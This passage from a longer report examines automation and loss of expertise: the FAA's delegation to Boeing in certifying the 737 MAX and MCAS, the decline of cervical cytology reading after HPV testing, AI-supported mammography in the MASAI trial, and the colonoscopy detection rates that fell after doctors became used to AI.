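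The FAA delegated more as the MAX project went on. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks, about a third. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%, according to the House committee, which cited an Inspector General's review. JATR found that the FAA had also let Boeing's delegates accept about 40% of the certification plans initially, and more later. Accepting a plan means agreeing how Boeing will show compliance with a rule, so Boeing employees could approve both the method and the result. JATR had not seen the FAA widely delegate the acceptance of plans elsewhere. Delegating most findings of compliance, however, was common. In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

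### The FAA's Boeing office

About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's ODA unit, according to JATR, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, six of them senior. They had to make findings on the tasks the FAA had kept and audit the Boeing unit. The office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's five airliner programmes, and some of them were new engineers with little certification experience.

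The ratio of 1,500 to 45 overstates the imbalance in the MAX review, because the Boeing unit covered all the company's airliners and other FAA offices also took part. The mix of experience in the FAA's Boeing office may have mattered more. JATR could not determine how many of the 18 less senior engineers were beginners, but it warned that training them would take up the six senior engineers' time. The lift office in the first section had the same problem after it shrank. The only staff count for the FAA's office is from 2019, and it does not show whether the office used to be larger or more experienced.

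### How MCAS went through the review

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing designed MCAS to keep the handling consistent with earlier models. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose and make the pilot's control column feel the way the rules require.

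Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. During flight testing, the MAX also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover that. JATR's chairman said this changed MCAS from a "relatively benign" system to a much more aggressive one. Boeing did not update the certification plans or some of the safety documents to describe the low-speed version.

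The rest of the paperwork also made MCAS hard to understand. Because the MAX was an amended design, many of its documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. The FAA received a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment, but the detailed analysis and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal documents. Even the summary arrived too late for the FAA to influence the design. The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS-related safety documents for its own engineers but later delegated it to Boeing.

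Some FAA staff heard about MCAS in briefings. JATR concluded that the agency was "not completely unaware" of the system, but that the information had gone in fragments to groups that were not in touch with each other. The separate FAA board that decides what training pilots need for a new model did not fully know about MCAS, because a description in the draft flight crew manual was missing from later versions. The board therefore could not judge whether pilots needed training on the system.

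An independent reviewer might have challenged the assumption in Boeing's safety case that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would move the stabiliser only about one degree in that time, which Boeing considered manageable. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. JATR found no studies to support the guidance, and noted that part of it dated from a time when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The experiments by Casner and colleagues in the previous section suggest that crews no longer do.

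Boeing also assumed that the aircraft would rarely be flying in the conditions relevant to an MCAS failure it had classed as hazardous. The probability of such a failure had to be no more than 1 in 10 million, and Boeing multiplied its estimate by 1 in 1,000 to account for how rare those conditions were. The system itself could then have a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 and still meet the limit. JATR said this was not a standard approach. In its view, the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing which flight tests to run, not for calculations of this kind.

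After the crashes, the FAA (2021) listed two faults in the MCAS software as safety issues. MCAS relied on a single sensor for the angle at which the wing meets the air, and it could reset and command the nose down again. JATR believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have demanded an issue paper, because no earlier design had used the stabiliser in this way. It believed the paper would probably have exposed the risk that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. JATR's reviewers were experienced and already knew how the aircraft had crashed, so they may have overestimated what the FAA's engineers would have found in 2016.

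### Why the FAA missed the danger

PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that JATR found the FAA "lacked the expertise" to understand MCAS. JATR's own wording is more cautious. It found that engineers in the FAA's Boeing office had, "in some cases", limited experience and knowledge of key technical aspects of the MAX, and that the FAA had very few specialists in how people interact with machines. It added that the office's engineers may have lacked the technical insight to assess compliance because they had not been involved enough.

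That last finding comes closest to Bainbridge's argument that people lose the ability to judge a process they no longer run. But it could also describe skilled engineers who did not know this aircraft, which is closer to lost situation awareness than to deskilling. Nobody had tested the FAA's engineers before delegation expanded, so any who lacked skill may have lost it or, if they were newer, never acquired it. An earlier failure suggests the weakness extended beyond the MAX. In 2013 the FAA grounded Boeing's 787 after two batteries caught fire. US accident investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had missed this when it reviewed the assessment.

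The evidence for a shortage of staff is more direct. JATR concluded that too few FAA specialists had taken part in the MAX review and that a lack of resources may have been one reason. In 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) found that engineers in the Boeing office were still struggling to balance certification against oversight. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported that the same audit found the FAA had limited engineering resources. A shortage could also erode expertise, because an office with too few experienced engineers has to delegate more, and the engineers it has then get less practice at making findings themselves. JATR addressed the first of these effects by recommending enough staff that a lack of experienced engineers would not force the FAA to delegate.

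Even a large and expert staff would have struggled with the information Boeing supplied. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reported JATR's conclusion that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about MCAS. The House committee found that several times Boeing's delegates knew important safety information and did not pass it to the FAA, because no rule required them to, although some had raised their concerns inside Boeing. According to DOT OIG, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An engineer given an outdated description of a system can miss a fault without having lost any skill, although a more experienced one might have asked what was missing.

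Management pressure affected both organisations. In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of the delegates said they had experienced "undue pressure". The FAA's Boeing office also found a problem when it interviewed delegates, and required the company to correct it. At the FAA, senior managers overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour on at least two matters, the protection of the MAX's rudder cables and of the 787 against lightning. In a 2020 survey, 56% of employees in the FAA's certification service said that outside influence on the agency was too great and was affecting safety. The rudder and lightning disputes show that the FAA still had engineers who could recognise a problem and object to it, but lacked the willingness to back them, which is also part of its institutional capacity.

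For MCAS, the evidence most strongly supports a combination of incomplete disclosure and too little involvement by FAA engineers. Staff shortages probably contributed to the engineers' limited involvement. A loss of individual skill is plausible, but nobody measured it. The documented cases of managers overruling FAA experts concern other parts of Boeing's aircraft.

### The case for delegation

The inquiries did not recommend ending delegation. JATR noted that most aviation authorities delegate to gain access to a pool of expertise, and said that extensive delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. View from the Wing argues that the FAA could not reproduce Boeing's technical organisation, and that the people who know most about a Boeing aircraft work for Boeing. If the FAA replaced the 1,500 delegates with its own staff, it would have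 to hire many of those staff from the industry it regulates, and their knowledge of current designs would start to go out of date once they stopped working on those designs.

Supporters can also point to the safety record from 2010 to 2018, when manufacturers did most of their own certification work and US airlines had one passenger fatality while operating more than 10 million flights a year. The House committee replied that this success had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent. The record is also weak evidence of how well delegation works for new designs, because many of the airliners in service were designed before the ODA system existed.

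Delegation lets a small staff concentrate on the difficult cases, but only if they can tell which cases are difficult. The FAA meant to review novel designs itself. MCAS was not obviously novel, because Boeing had already put a system with the same name on a military tanker. JATR thought the MAX version differed enough that Boeing should have pointed it out clearly to the FAA's technical staff. JATR could not tell how anyone chose which items to present to those staff, whereas other authorities had published criteria, such as how critical or new a feature was. Sorting the work takes some of the same expertise as reviewing it, so a regulator that delegates most reviews still has to maintain that expertise. It also needs a way to find out about changes the company has not flagged.

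### Reform after the crashes

The FAA had to approve the MAX again before airlines could resume flying it. Even then, according to Senate Commerce Committee staff, Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

In 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It required the FAA to limit companies' interference with their delegates and to set up an expert panel. It also allowed larger fines for pressuring delegates, as Fierce Electronics reported in *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Boeing had agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of such pressure.

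The rules on interference took time to have any effect. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) examined 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had reported. Boeing had cut the time it took to report a case from almost six months to a week or less, but its reports still lacked details the FAA needed. The FAA had closed 14 of the 34 cases, after 335 days on average, and the other 20 had been open for an average of more than 454 days. The rule for amended designs has changed even more slowly. The official summary of DOT OIG's 2021 audit still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including one to update that rule.

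In February 2024, the expert panel reported on Boeing's safety culture and its safety management system, a company-wide process for finding hazards before they cause accidents. The panel made 31 recommendations about both, and about the FAA's ability to oversee the system. By then the FAA had audited the system only once, in June 2021, and found nothing unsatisfactory. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA had failed to address significant weaknesses that the panel later identified.

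### The door plug and the return of delegation

On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX soon after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier. Its workers had opened the plug at the factory to repair damaged rivets, and a photograph taken after they closed it showed no retaining bolts in three visible places. This was a manufacturing fault, unlike the design fault in MCAS. The FAA temporarily grounded some MAX aircraft, gave Boeing 90 days to produce an improvement plan and stopped it from increasing production. Fortune (2025) reported that the FAA later sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations around that time, including some related to the door plug. The Lynnwood Times reported that production was still limited to 38 MAX aircraft a month in September 2025.

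The FAA had already taken back the task of issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAXs in 2019 and for new 787s in 2022. In August 2023, after its inspectors had done more than 900 of these inspections, FAA officials asked to return the task to Boeing. The official who drafted the request said that quality had steadily improved, but when DOT OIG auditors analysed that official's data on the 737, they found that the average number of problems per inspection had risen by nearly three between December 2020 and July 2023. The FAA had done only three 787 inspections before the request. Its managers also did not know that colleagues were still investigating allegations of undue pressure on delegates. When the auditors asked what criteria Boeing had to meet, the FAA could not produce any and referred them to a Boeing approach. The door plug blew out before senior officials had approved the request.

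Taking the inspections back gave the FAA direct evidence about Boeing's aircraft, but the agency did not analyse it well enough to notice the trend. Its wider oversight of Boeing's factories had similar weaknesses. DOT OIG found that inspectors chose what to audit partly based on their own experience, which was often narrow when the FAA hired them. They mostly worked the weekday first shift, so they missed tasks that Boeing did at other times. The FAA's database recorded a manufacturing process only if an inspector found something wrong with it, so the agency could not tell which processes it had never checked. Boeing itself had disclosed about 63% of the nearly 1,100 cases of it breaking the rules.

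On 29 September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again for some aircraft, with the agency and the company issuing them in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). In July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could issue them for all new MAX and 787 aircraft, because eight months of data had shown "comparable production quality findings" whether the FAA or Boeing issued the certificate (FAA, 2026). This is better evidence than the FAA had in 2023, but similar findings could also mean that both groups miss the same faults. Only deliberately planting faults would show how many each group misses. The decision covers finished aircraft only and does not let Boeing approve new designs such as the MAX 7 and MAX 10.

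The FAA says its inspectors can now spend more time looking for risks earlier in production. Its July 2026 announcement does not include the number of certification engineers it employs. View from the Wing reports about 400, with fewer than 100 historically assigned to Boeing, but gives no source. In 2019, JATR asked the FAA to check whether its Boeing office had enough experienced specialists. These figures are too uncertain to show whether it does now.

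## Cancer-screening readers: fewer smears and mammograms to read

Cancer-screening programmes test large numbers of people who feel well, and trained readers examine the resulting slides and X-rays for early signs of disease. Most cases are normal, and automated tests and AI systems now deal with many of them, so readers have less to examine. Cervical screening readers have lost most of their work, and their laboratories have counted both slides and readers, so changes in staffing are better documented here than at the FAA.

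### Reading a cervical smear

For a smear test, a nurse or doctor brushes cells from the cervix and a laboratory transfers them to a glass slide. A cytology screener, trained for two years to recognise abnormal cells, then moves the slide under a microscope in overlapping sweeps until she has seen all of it. A single abnormal cell makes the result abnormal. According to *Cervical screening*, the guidance for laboratories in England's national programme, screeners can do this safely for about four hours a day. If the screener finds nothing, a colleague looks over the slide for at least a minute. If she finds something, a more experienced colleague checks it, and a pathologist or consultant scientist issues the report.

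Laboratories at 59 sites in England examined 3.2 million cervical samples in 2014-15, according to the government agency Public Health England (PHE Screening, *PHE announces help for cervical screening laboratories*, 2016).

### Computers that searched the slide

Early automation helped screeners search the slide. *MAVARIC* (2011) reports an English trial of machines that detected abnormal-looking areas and showed them to a screener on an automated microscope, so she did not have to scan the whole slide. The researchers hoped this would help the same workforce find more disease and read more slides.

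The trial collected 73,266 samples between 2006 and 2009. Staff read about a third only by hand and the rest both by hand and with a machine, so the researchers could compare the two methods on the same slides. They measured how many women with moderate or severe precancerous changes, known as CIN2+, each method found. LabMedica's *Manual cytology preferred to automatic method* reported that reading with the machines was 8% less sensitive than reading by hand, a difference of 6.3 percentage points. Productivity rose by 60% to 80%, but the researchers did not recommend reading with the machines for routine screening.

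One feature of the FocalPoint machine did better. It could set aside slides it classed as needing no further review, and on routine samples this would have missed fewer than 1% of CIN2+ cases. Wales began using FocalPoint in October 2012. According to *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh programme, staff there had to check only about 20% of the slides the machine classed as negative.

### Testing for the virus first

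The second wave of automation removed most of the slides. High-risk types of human papillomavirus (HPV) cause almost all cervical cancers, and an automated analyser can test a sample for them. If it finds none, the laboratory makes no slide, and software may release the result without anyone reviewing it. Screeners read slides only from women who test positive. Programmes therefore need the screener's skill less often, although no machine has taken it over, because the analyser does not look for abnormal cells.

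The change to testing for HPV first was good for patients. *Cytology interpretation after a change to HPV testing in primary cervical screening* (Rebolj, Mathews and colleagues, 2022) reports on an English pilot in which six laboratories tested 403,269 women for HPV first and screened 931,539 others by reading smears. Referrals from the first test found 16.4 cases of CIN2+ per 1,000 women with HPV testing, compared with 14.5 with smears. Repeat tests over the next two years found further cases in HPV-positive women whose first slide had looked normal. The pilot did not assign women to the two methods at random, but the researchers adjusted for age and deprivation.

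These are precancerous changes, and cancers prevented are harder to count. *Implementation of Australia's renewed cervical screening program* forecasts that Australia's switch would reduce cervical cancer cases and deaths by another 20–30%. Cancer usually takes at least ten years to develop after infection, so cancer statistics will be slow to confirm the forecast.

England completed its switch in December 2019. NHS Digital's *Appendix J*, part of the official screening statistics, cited evidence that the need to read slides might fall by 80–85%. *Cervical Cytology Workforce Survey 2024* (Cropper, 2024) covered all 11 laboratories in England, Scotland and Wales, which together received about 3.84 million samples and read about 548,000 slides. That is 83% fewer slides than England's laboratories alone examined in 2014-15, in line with that estimate.

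### Screeners left before the slides did

England's laboratories ran short of screeners while they still had millions of smears to read. By September 2016, the UK's screening committee had recommended HPV testing, and many laboratories were already struggling to meet demand. PHE Screening's *New guidance to help cervical screening providers reduce cytology backlogs* (2017) described a national shortage of capacity, with some laboratories failing to get results to women within 14 days.

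NHS Digital blames the plans for much of this. Laboratories struggled to keep or recruit people for work that was about to shrink, and women had been waiting longer for results since 2016-17. The Biomedical Scientist, a professional magazine, compared an enforced change of career to a bereavement. The union Unite (2019) said in May that staff feared for their jobs while the backlog of tests grew. NHS Digital gives no count of departures, so it is unclear how much of the shortage the plans caused.

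The arrival of HPV testing had worsened the backlog, but the programme also used the testing to reduce it. The pilot laboratories moved more of their samples to HPV testing, which freed their screeners to help laboratories that were behind. Some other laboratories switched early. During 2019-20 the 45 remaining laboratories merged their work into eight. The British Association for Cytopathology's *Calling all cytology screeners* invited screeners who were no longer needed to retrain as mammographers, who take breast X-rays but do not read them. Those who accepted would stay in cancer screening but no longer use their microscope skills.

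Australia planned to replace smears every two years with HPV tests every five, beginning on 1 May 2017. According to *Transitioning from cytology-based screening to HPV-based screening at longer intervals*, the government expected to phase out conventional smears within 6–12 months by ending payment for them. Laboratories reduced their cytology workforce in preparation, but a new national patient register was not ready, and the government postponed the change to 1 December. It paid laboratories a subsidy to keep the old service going for the extra seven months.

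*The early impacts of primary HPV cervical screening implementation in Australia* (Bavor, Brotherton and colleagues, 2023) analyses interviews with 24 people who discussed the effect on laboratories. Many said that laboratories had made most of their cytologists redundant. One laboratory representative described trying to hire screeners during the new system's seven-month delay, finding few, and training people with less experience. Absences rose, and a few staff failed quality checks, so the laboratory had to review a whole year's work. This is one person's account, and staff who expect to lose their jobs may read carelessly without having lost any skill. Still, the account shows that a laboratory can quickly lose the ability to do the old work.

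### How many readers a laboratory can keep

Abnormal cells can be sparse and easy to confuse with harmless changes, so screening programmes require screeners to read a minimum number of slides to stay good at recognising them. UK programmes used to require 3,000 slides a year. Nuttall (2022) argued in *Considerations to inform minimum slide numbers to maintain cytology triage screening competencies* for revised minimums because HPV testing would cut the number of slides by 85–90%. England now requires 1,500 a year from anyone who does the first reading, whatever hours they work. Scientists with an advanced diploma, who can report abnormal slides, must report or review at least 750.

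Setting a minimum number of slides for each reader also limits how many qualified readers a laboratory can have. The laboratory listed first in Cropper's survey received 141,889 samples, which would keep 47 readers qualified at 3,000 slides each if staff had to read them all. Only 25,229 samples needed a slide, enough for eight readers at 3,000 each or 16 at 1,500. Halving the minimum therefore let a laboratory keep twice as many qualified readers, each with less practice.

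*Cervical screening* also includes a formula for the minimum number of staff needed. At the traditional rate of five slides an hour, for five hours a day and 220 days a year, one screener reads 5,500 slides. At that rate, the same laboratory would need at least five readers. It had seven and said it was three short, perhaps because some worked part-time or had other duties.

Five laboratories supplied complete staffing figures. The table compares the number of first readers each could keep qualified with the number it had.

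| Laboratory in Cropper's survey | Slides a year | Most readers possible at 1,500 slides each | First readers in post | Reported shortfall | Average slides per reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,229 | 16 | 7 | 3 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 64,041 | 42 | 14 | 5 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 70,922 | 47 | 16 | 4 | 4,400 |
| 7 | 19,900 | 13 | 7 | 2 | 2,800 |
| 11 | 73,196 | 48 | 19 | 4 | 3,900 |

None of the five was close to its limit. The averages are somewhat too high, because several laboratories in the survey also asked more senior staff to do first readings, but the remaining readers clearly had enough slides to practise on. The laboratories were short of staff. Across all 11 laboratories, 20 of about 76 cytology screeners expected to retire within five years, and only eight were in training. Of the 42 consultant scientists who report abnormal slides, 14 expected to retire within two years. Every laboratory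 with vacancies found them hard to fill, and one said there was no longer a pool of senior staff to recruit from.

The minimum could start to matter as the number of slides falls. From July 2025 NHS England (2025) extended the interval between tests from three years to five for people aged 25 to 49 who test negative. In the long run that could mean 40% fewer routine tests in this age group. If the first laboratory filled its three missing posts and its slides then fell by 40%, it would have about 15,100 slides, just enough for ten readers to meet the minimum. Any slides given to a trainee would then be ones a qualified colleague needed. The new interval alone would probably not cause so large a fall.

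According to Rebolj and colleagues, the profession's code of practice required each laboratory to read at least 35,000 slides a year. Five of the 11 laboratories in the 2024 survey read fewer than that. Merging small laboratories would give each site more slides and more senior staff to teach newcomers. But experienced staff might leave rather than move, because laboratories said staff were no longer relocating.

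The 11 laboratories could not return to reading every smear. Their roughly 160 first readers could read about 900,000 slides a year at the traditional rate, less than a quarter of the samples that arrived. England's guidance does not ask the laboratories to do so. Its contingency plans for a breakdown rely on spare analysers, rapid repairs and other laboratories. But the programme still relies on readers to decide which HPV-positive women need further examination straight away.

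### What the remaining slides do to readers

Screeners now read fewer slides, but a much larger share of them are abnormal. In the English pilot, 3.6% of women screened by smear reading went straight to colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix, compared with about a third of HPV-positive women. At those rates, a screener who read 3,000 unsorted slides would see about 110 that led to a referral, while one who read 1,500 HPV-positive slides would see about 500. The lower minimum can therefore give screeners more practice with abnormal cells than the old one did.

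Readers who know that every slide comes from an HPV-positive woman could become more alert, or they could report abnormalities that are not there. Rebolj and colleagues were able to examine this in the pilot because the same staff read slides with and without knowing the HPV result. When they knew the woman was positive, they reported borderline changes 35% more often and mild abnormalities 15% more often. Women referred after these readings were at least as likely to have CIN2+ as before, so the extra referrals were not mainly false alarms. Among women over 50 with a severe-looking result, the proportion with CIN2+ rose from 71% to 83%. The researchers thought that knowing about the infection helped screeners distinguish real disease from changes caused by ageing.

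Expectation seems to affect quality checks as well. According to *Cervical screening*, a colleague who rechecks slides already passed as normal expects to find nothing abnormal. A colleague who checks the slides before the main reading, while all the abnormal ones are still in the pile, is less likely to miss one.

The pilot's screeners were still reading ordinary smears, though, so they had plenty of recent experience with normal cells. Their results do not show how well someone reads after years of seeing only HPV-positive slides, or how well a trainee learns who has never read thousands of ordinary ones. Trainees still see normal cells, because two-thirds of HPV-positive slides look normal, but they have far fewer slides to learn from and fewer places to train.

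Saeed-Chesterman (2025), writing for the Royal College of Pathologists, points out that HPV vaccination has also lowered the number of severe abnormalities and could weaken expertise in diagnosing them. Automation would not be the cause of that deskilling. *Is Primary HPV with Secondary p16/Ki67 Dual-Stain an Alternative HSIL-Risk Detection Strategy* raises a related concern that losing experienced readers could lower the quality of slide reading in countries with many scattered laboratories.

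None of this evidence measures whether screeners have become worse. English laboratories calculate each reader's sensitivity by comparing the first reading with the final report, and expect it to exceed 95% for severe abnormalities. Readers must also pass external tests. But a slide that everyone in the laboratory misreads does not lower anyone's score. Scores from before 2019 are also a poor baseline because they came from a different mix of slides.

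A missed abnormality also does less harm than it used to. Under the old system, a woman whose smear looked normal might not return for three or five years. An HPV-positive woman with a normal slide now returns after 12 months. If she is still positive, she returns again at 24 months and goes to colposcopy whatever the slide shows. In the pilot, about 30% of CIN2+ cases were found only through these later tests. The tests work only if women come back, and about 15% of those recalled missed one or both appointments.

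### AI in place of the second mammogram reader

In breast screening, AI examines the same images as the human reader. Sweden traditionally has two breast radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could make the second reading unnecessary for most women. The AI gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas to help them.

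*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to screening by two readers without AI. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next round, or within two years of the last round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88.

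The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse, meaning that it led to no more than 20% more interval cancers. The confidence interval for the ratio was 0.65 to 1.18, which is within that limit. Because this range also includes an increase, the result does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the difference as a 12% reduction, which overstates the evidence. The result for sensitivity was clearer. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

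Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI cut the reading workload by 44% and that screening found 29% more cancers. Suppose a unit screens 50,000 women a year, with two readers per woman, and requires each radiologist to make at least 5,000 readings a year. Its 100,000 readings are enough for 20 radiologists to stay qualified. After a 44% cut, 56,000 readings remain, enough for 11. All 20 would average 2,800 each, so the unit would have to lower the minimum, move some radiologists elsewhere or give them other images to read.

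The mix of images changes less than in cervical screening. Radiologists still see every woman's mammogram once, including all the normal ones, and the second readings they lose are mostly of low-risk images. The bigger change is that only one radiologist reads each low-risk image. Disagreements between two readers can show each of them what they missed, so a trainee may learn less from reading alone. Radiologists also work with the AI's score and marks, which gives them less practice at searching without help and may encourage automation bias. MASAI measured how well radiologists and AI screened together, so it provides little evidence of how those radiologists would perform if the AI were switched off after several years.

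According to Lund University, many Swedish regions and other parts of Europe had started using AI in breast screening by 2026. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said starting required little more than connecting the software to existing systems. Adoption on this scale could give radiologists less practice reading mammograms without the laboratory closures that made the change visible in cervical screening.

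### Whether automation relieves a shortage

Readers were scarce before these systems arrived, and that shortage is a good reason to adopt the systems. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* lists staff shortages among the reasons laboratories wanted to automate smear reading. Breast radiologists are also in short supply, and Jessie Gommers said in AJMC's *Change is Coming* that AI could free them for other clinical work and perhaps shorten patients' waits. A system that needs fewer readers may help a short-staffed programme deliver results on time.

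This argument is only partly right for cervical screening in Britain. HPV testing removed most of the slides, and the remaining screeners could not have kept up without it. But people left and training shrank as the work declined, so by 2024 laboratories were again short of readers, even though they had only a sixth as many slides to read. Some laboratories told Cropper that they needed AI to keep the service running. Saeed-Chesterman reports that pilots of AI-assisted slide reading are under way.

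Radiologists are less likely than cytology screeners to leave when there is less screening work. Most cytology screeners had one main task, and when it shrank they had little reason to stay. A breast radiologist who reads fewer screening mammograms can still examine patients with symptoms, take biopsies and read other scans. Some of that work keeps up the same skills, so a programme could have far fewer screening readings and still keep the people who can do them. It would still have to train new radiologists on fewer screening images.

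## Colonoscopy: detection without AI after routine use of AI

Colonoscopy studies have compared how well doctors perform without AI before it was introduced and after they have become used to it, whereas the Swedish mammography trial measured how well radiologists screened with AI. The first of these colonoscopy studies, in Poland, found that doctors detected growths in fewer patients than before. Later studies in Japan and Norway found no such decline.

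### How doctors search the bowel and what the AI adds

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel to its far end, then inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the tube. The doctor mainly looks for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer, and can usually remove them during the same examination.

The standard measure of how well a doctor searches is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* that each extra percentage point is associated with about a 3% lower risk of the patient developing bowel cancer before the next examination. For screening colonoscopies, European guidelines recommend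 a rate of at least 25% and American ones at least 35%. Studies in which patients had two colonoscopies in a row suggest that doctors miss about a quarter of adenomas.

A doctor can miss an adenoma because the camera never shows it, for example when it lies behind a fold, or because the doctor does not recognise it on the screen. AI detection helps with the second problem. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical system, which analyses the live video and draws a green box around anything that looks like a polyp (a growth on the lining). The doctor then decides whether it is one. The AI can only mark what the camera shows, so the patient still depends on the doctor to inspect the whole lining.

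In trials, detection usually improves when doctors use AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. Results in everyday practice are less consistent. At Stanford, Zhou's hospital, the rate was 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without, and the endoscopy unit stopped using the system.

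### The fall in detection at four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in roughly the three months before and the three months after the centres began using AI. They began between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a larger trial. After that, the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study leaves out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

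All 19 doctors were specialists who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The researchers included only doctors who had worked in both periods, so staff turnover cannot explain the result.

| Period | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found | Patients per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 226 (28.4%) | 284 |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) | 224 |
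| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) | 253 |

Without AI, the adenoma detection rate was 6.0 percentage points lower after routine use of AI than before it, so doctors found an adenoma in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 examined. The 95% confidence interval is 1.6 to 10.5 points, or 16 to 105 patients per 1,000, so the estimate is rough.

If a six-point fall lasted, the relationship that Altal and colleagues describe would imply that the risk of later cancer was about a fifth higher. That relationship comes from comparing detection rates with later cancers, but nobody has followed these Polish patients to see how many developed the disease. Doctors found 62 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 1,000 colonoscopies before the AI and 63 after. They found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a change, but the measurable decline was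 in ordinary adenomas.

The decline also varied between centres and between doctors. At one centre the rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6%, while at another it fell only from 21.7% to 20.9%. Excluding the centre with the largest drop, the combined rate at the other three fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, which could be due to chance, according to a simple test. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 male doctors' rate from 25.2% to 22.4%. Budzyń and colleagues do not claim to know why the women's rate fell further. Most doctors' rates declined, but each doctor performed too few colonoscopies for the individual figures to be very reliable.

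### What else changed that winter

The researchers compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have affected detection. To adjust for some of these changes, they used a statistical model that held constant the patient's sex, whether the patient was 60 or older, whether there were alarming symptoms such as bleeding, and which doctor performed the examination. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89), meaning that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the AI arrived. Applied to the starting rate of 28.4%, this ratio would give a rate of about 21.5%, close to what doctors actually achieved.

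The adjustment accounts fairly well for age and sex. Patients in the second period were more often men, who have more adenomas, but they were also younger, and younger people have fewer. It accounts less well for why patients were examined, because the researchers did not know the reason for 37% of them. Zhou thinks some differences between the two groups probably remain.

The centres turned the AI on or off by date, so doctors could not reserve it for patients they found difficult. But Zhou points out that the paper is unclear about whether every patient examined without AI in the second period was randomly assigned. Even perfect random assignment would only make patients on AI days comparable with patients on other days in the same months, so the winter's patients could still differ from the autumn's.

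The study's statistical model did not include workload, although the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that busier and more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas whether or not they had used AI.

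The doctors may not have been twice as busy, though. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so its totals include the patients who filled the gap but not the screening patients they replaced. Total workload could have risen much less than those totals did. The suspension may also have changed the mix of patients, since people who had waited months could differ from those the centres saw in the autumn. Budzyń and colleagues list the suspension as a possible confounder, a separate change that could produce the same result.

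Two other explanations remain possible. Doctors may have spent less time inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope, which would lower detection. Fuller schedules or reliance on the AI could have caused this, but the study had no data on withdrawal time. Regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good period to be followed by a more ordinary one, may explain why detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest. It is a weaker explanation for the overall decline, because rates at the low-detection centres should then have risen, and they fell slightly too.

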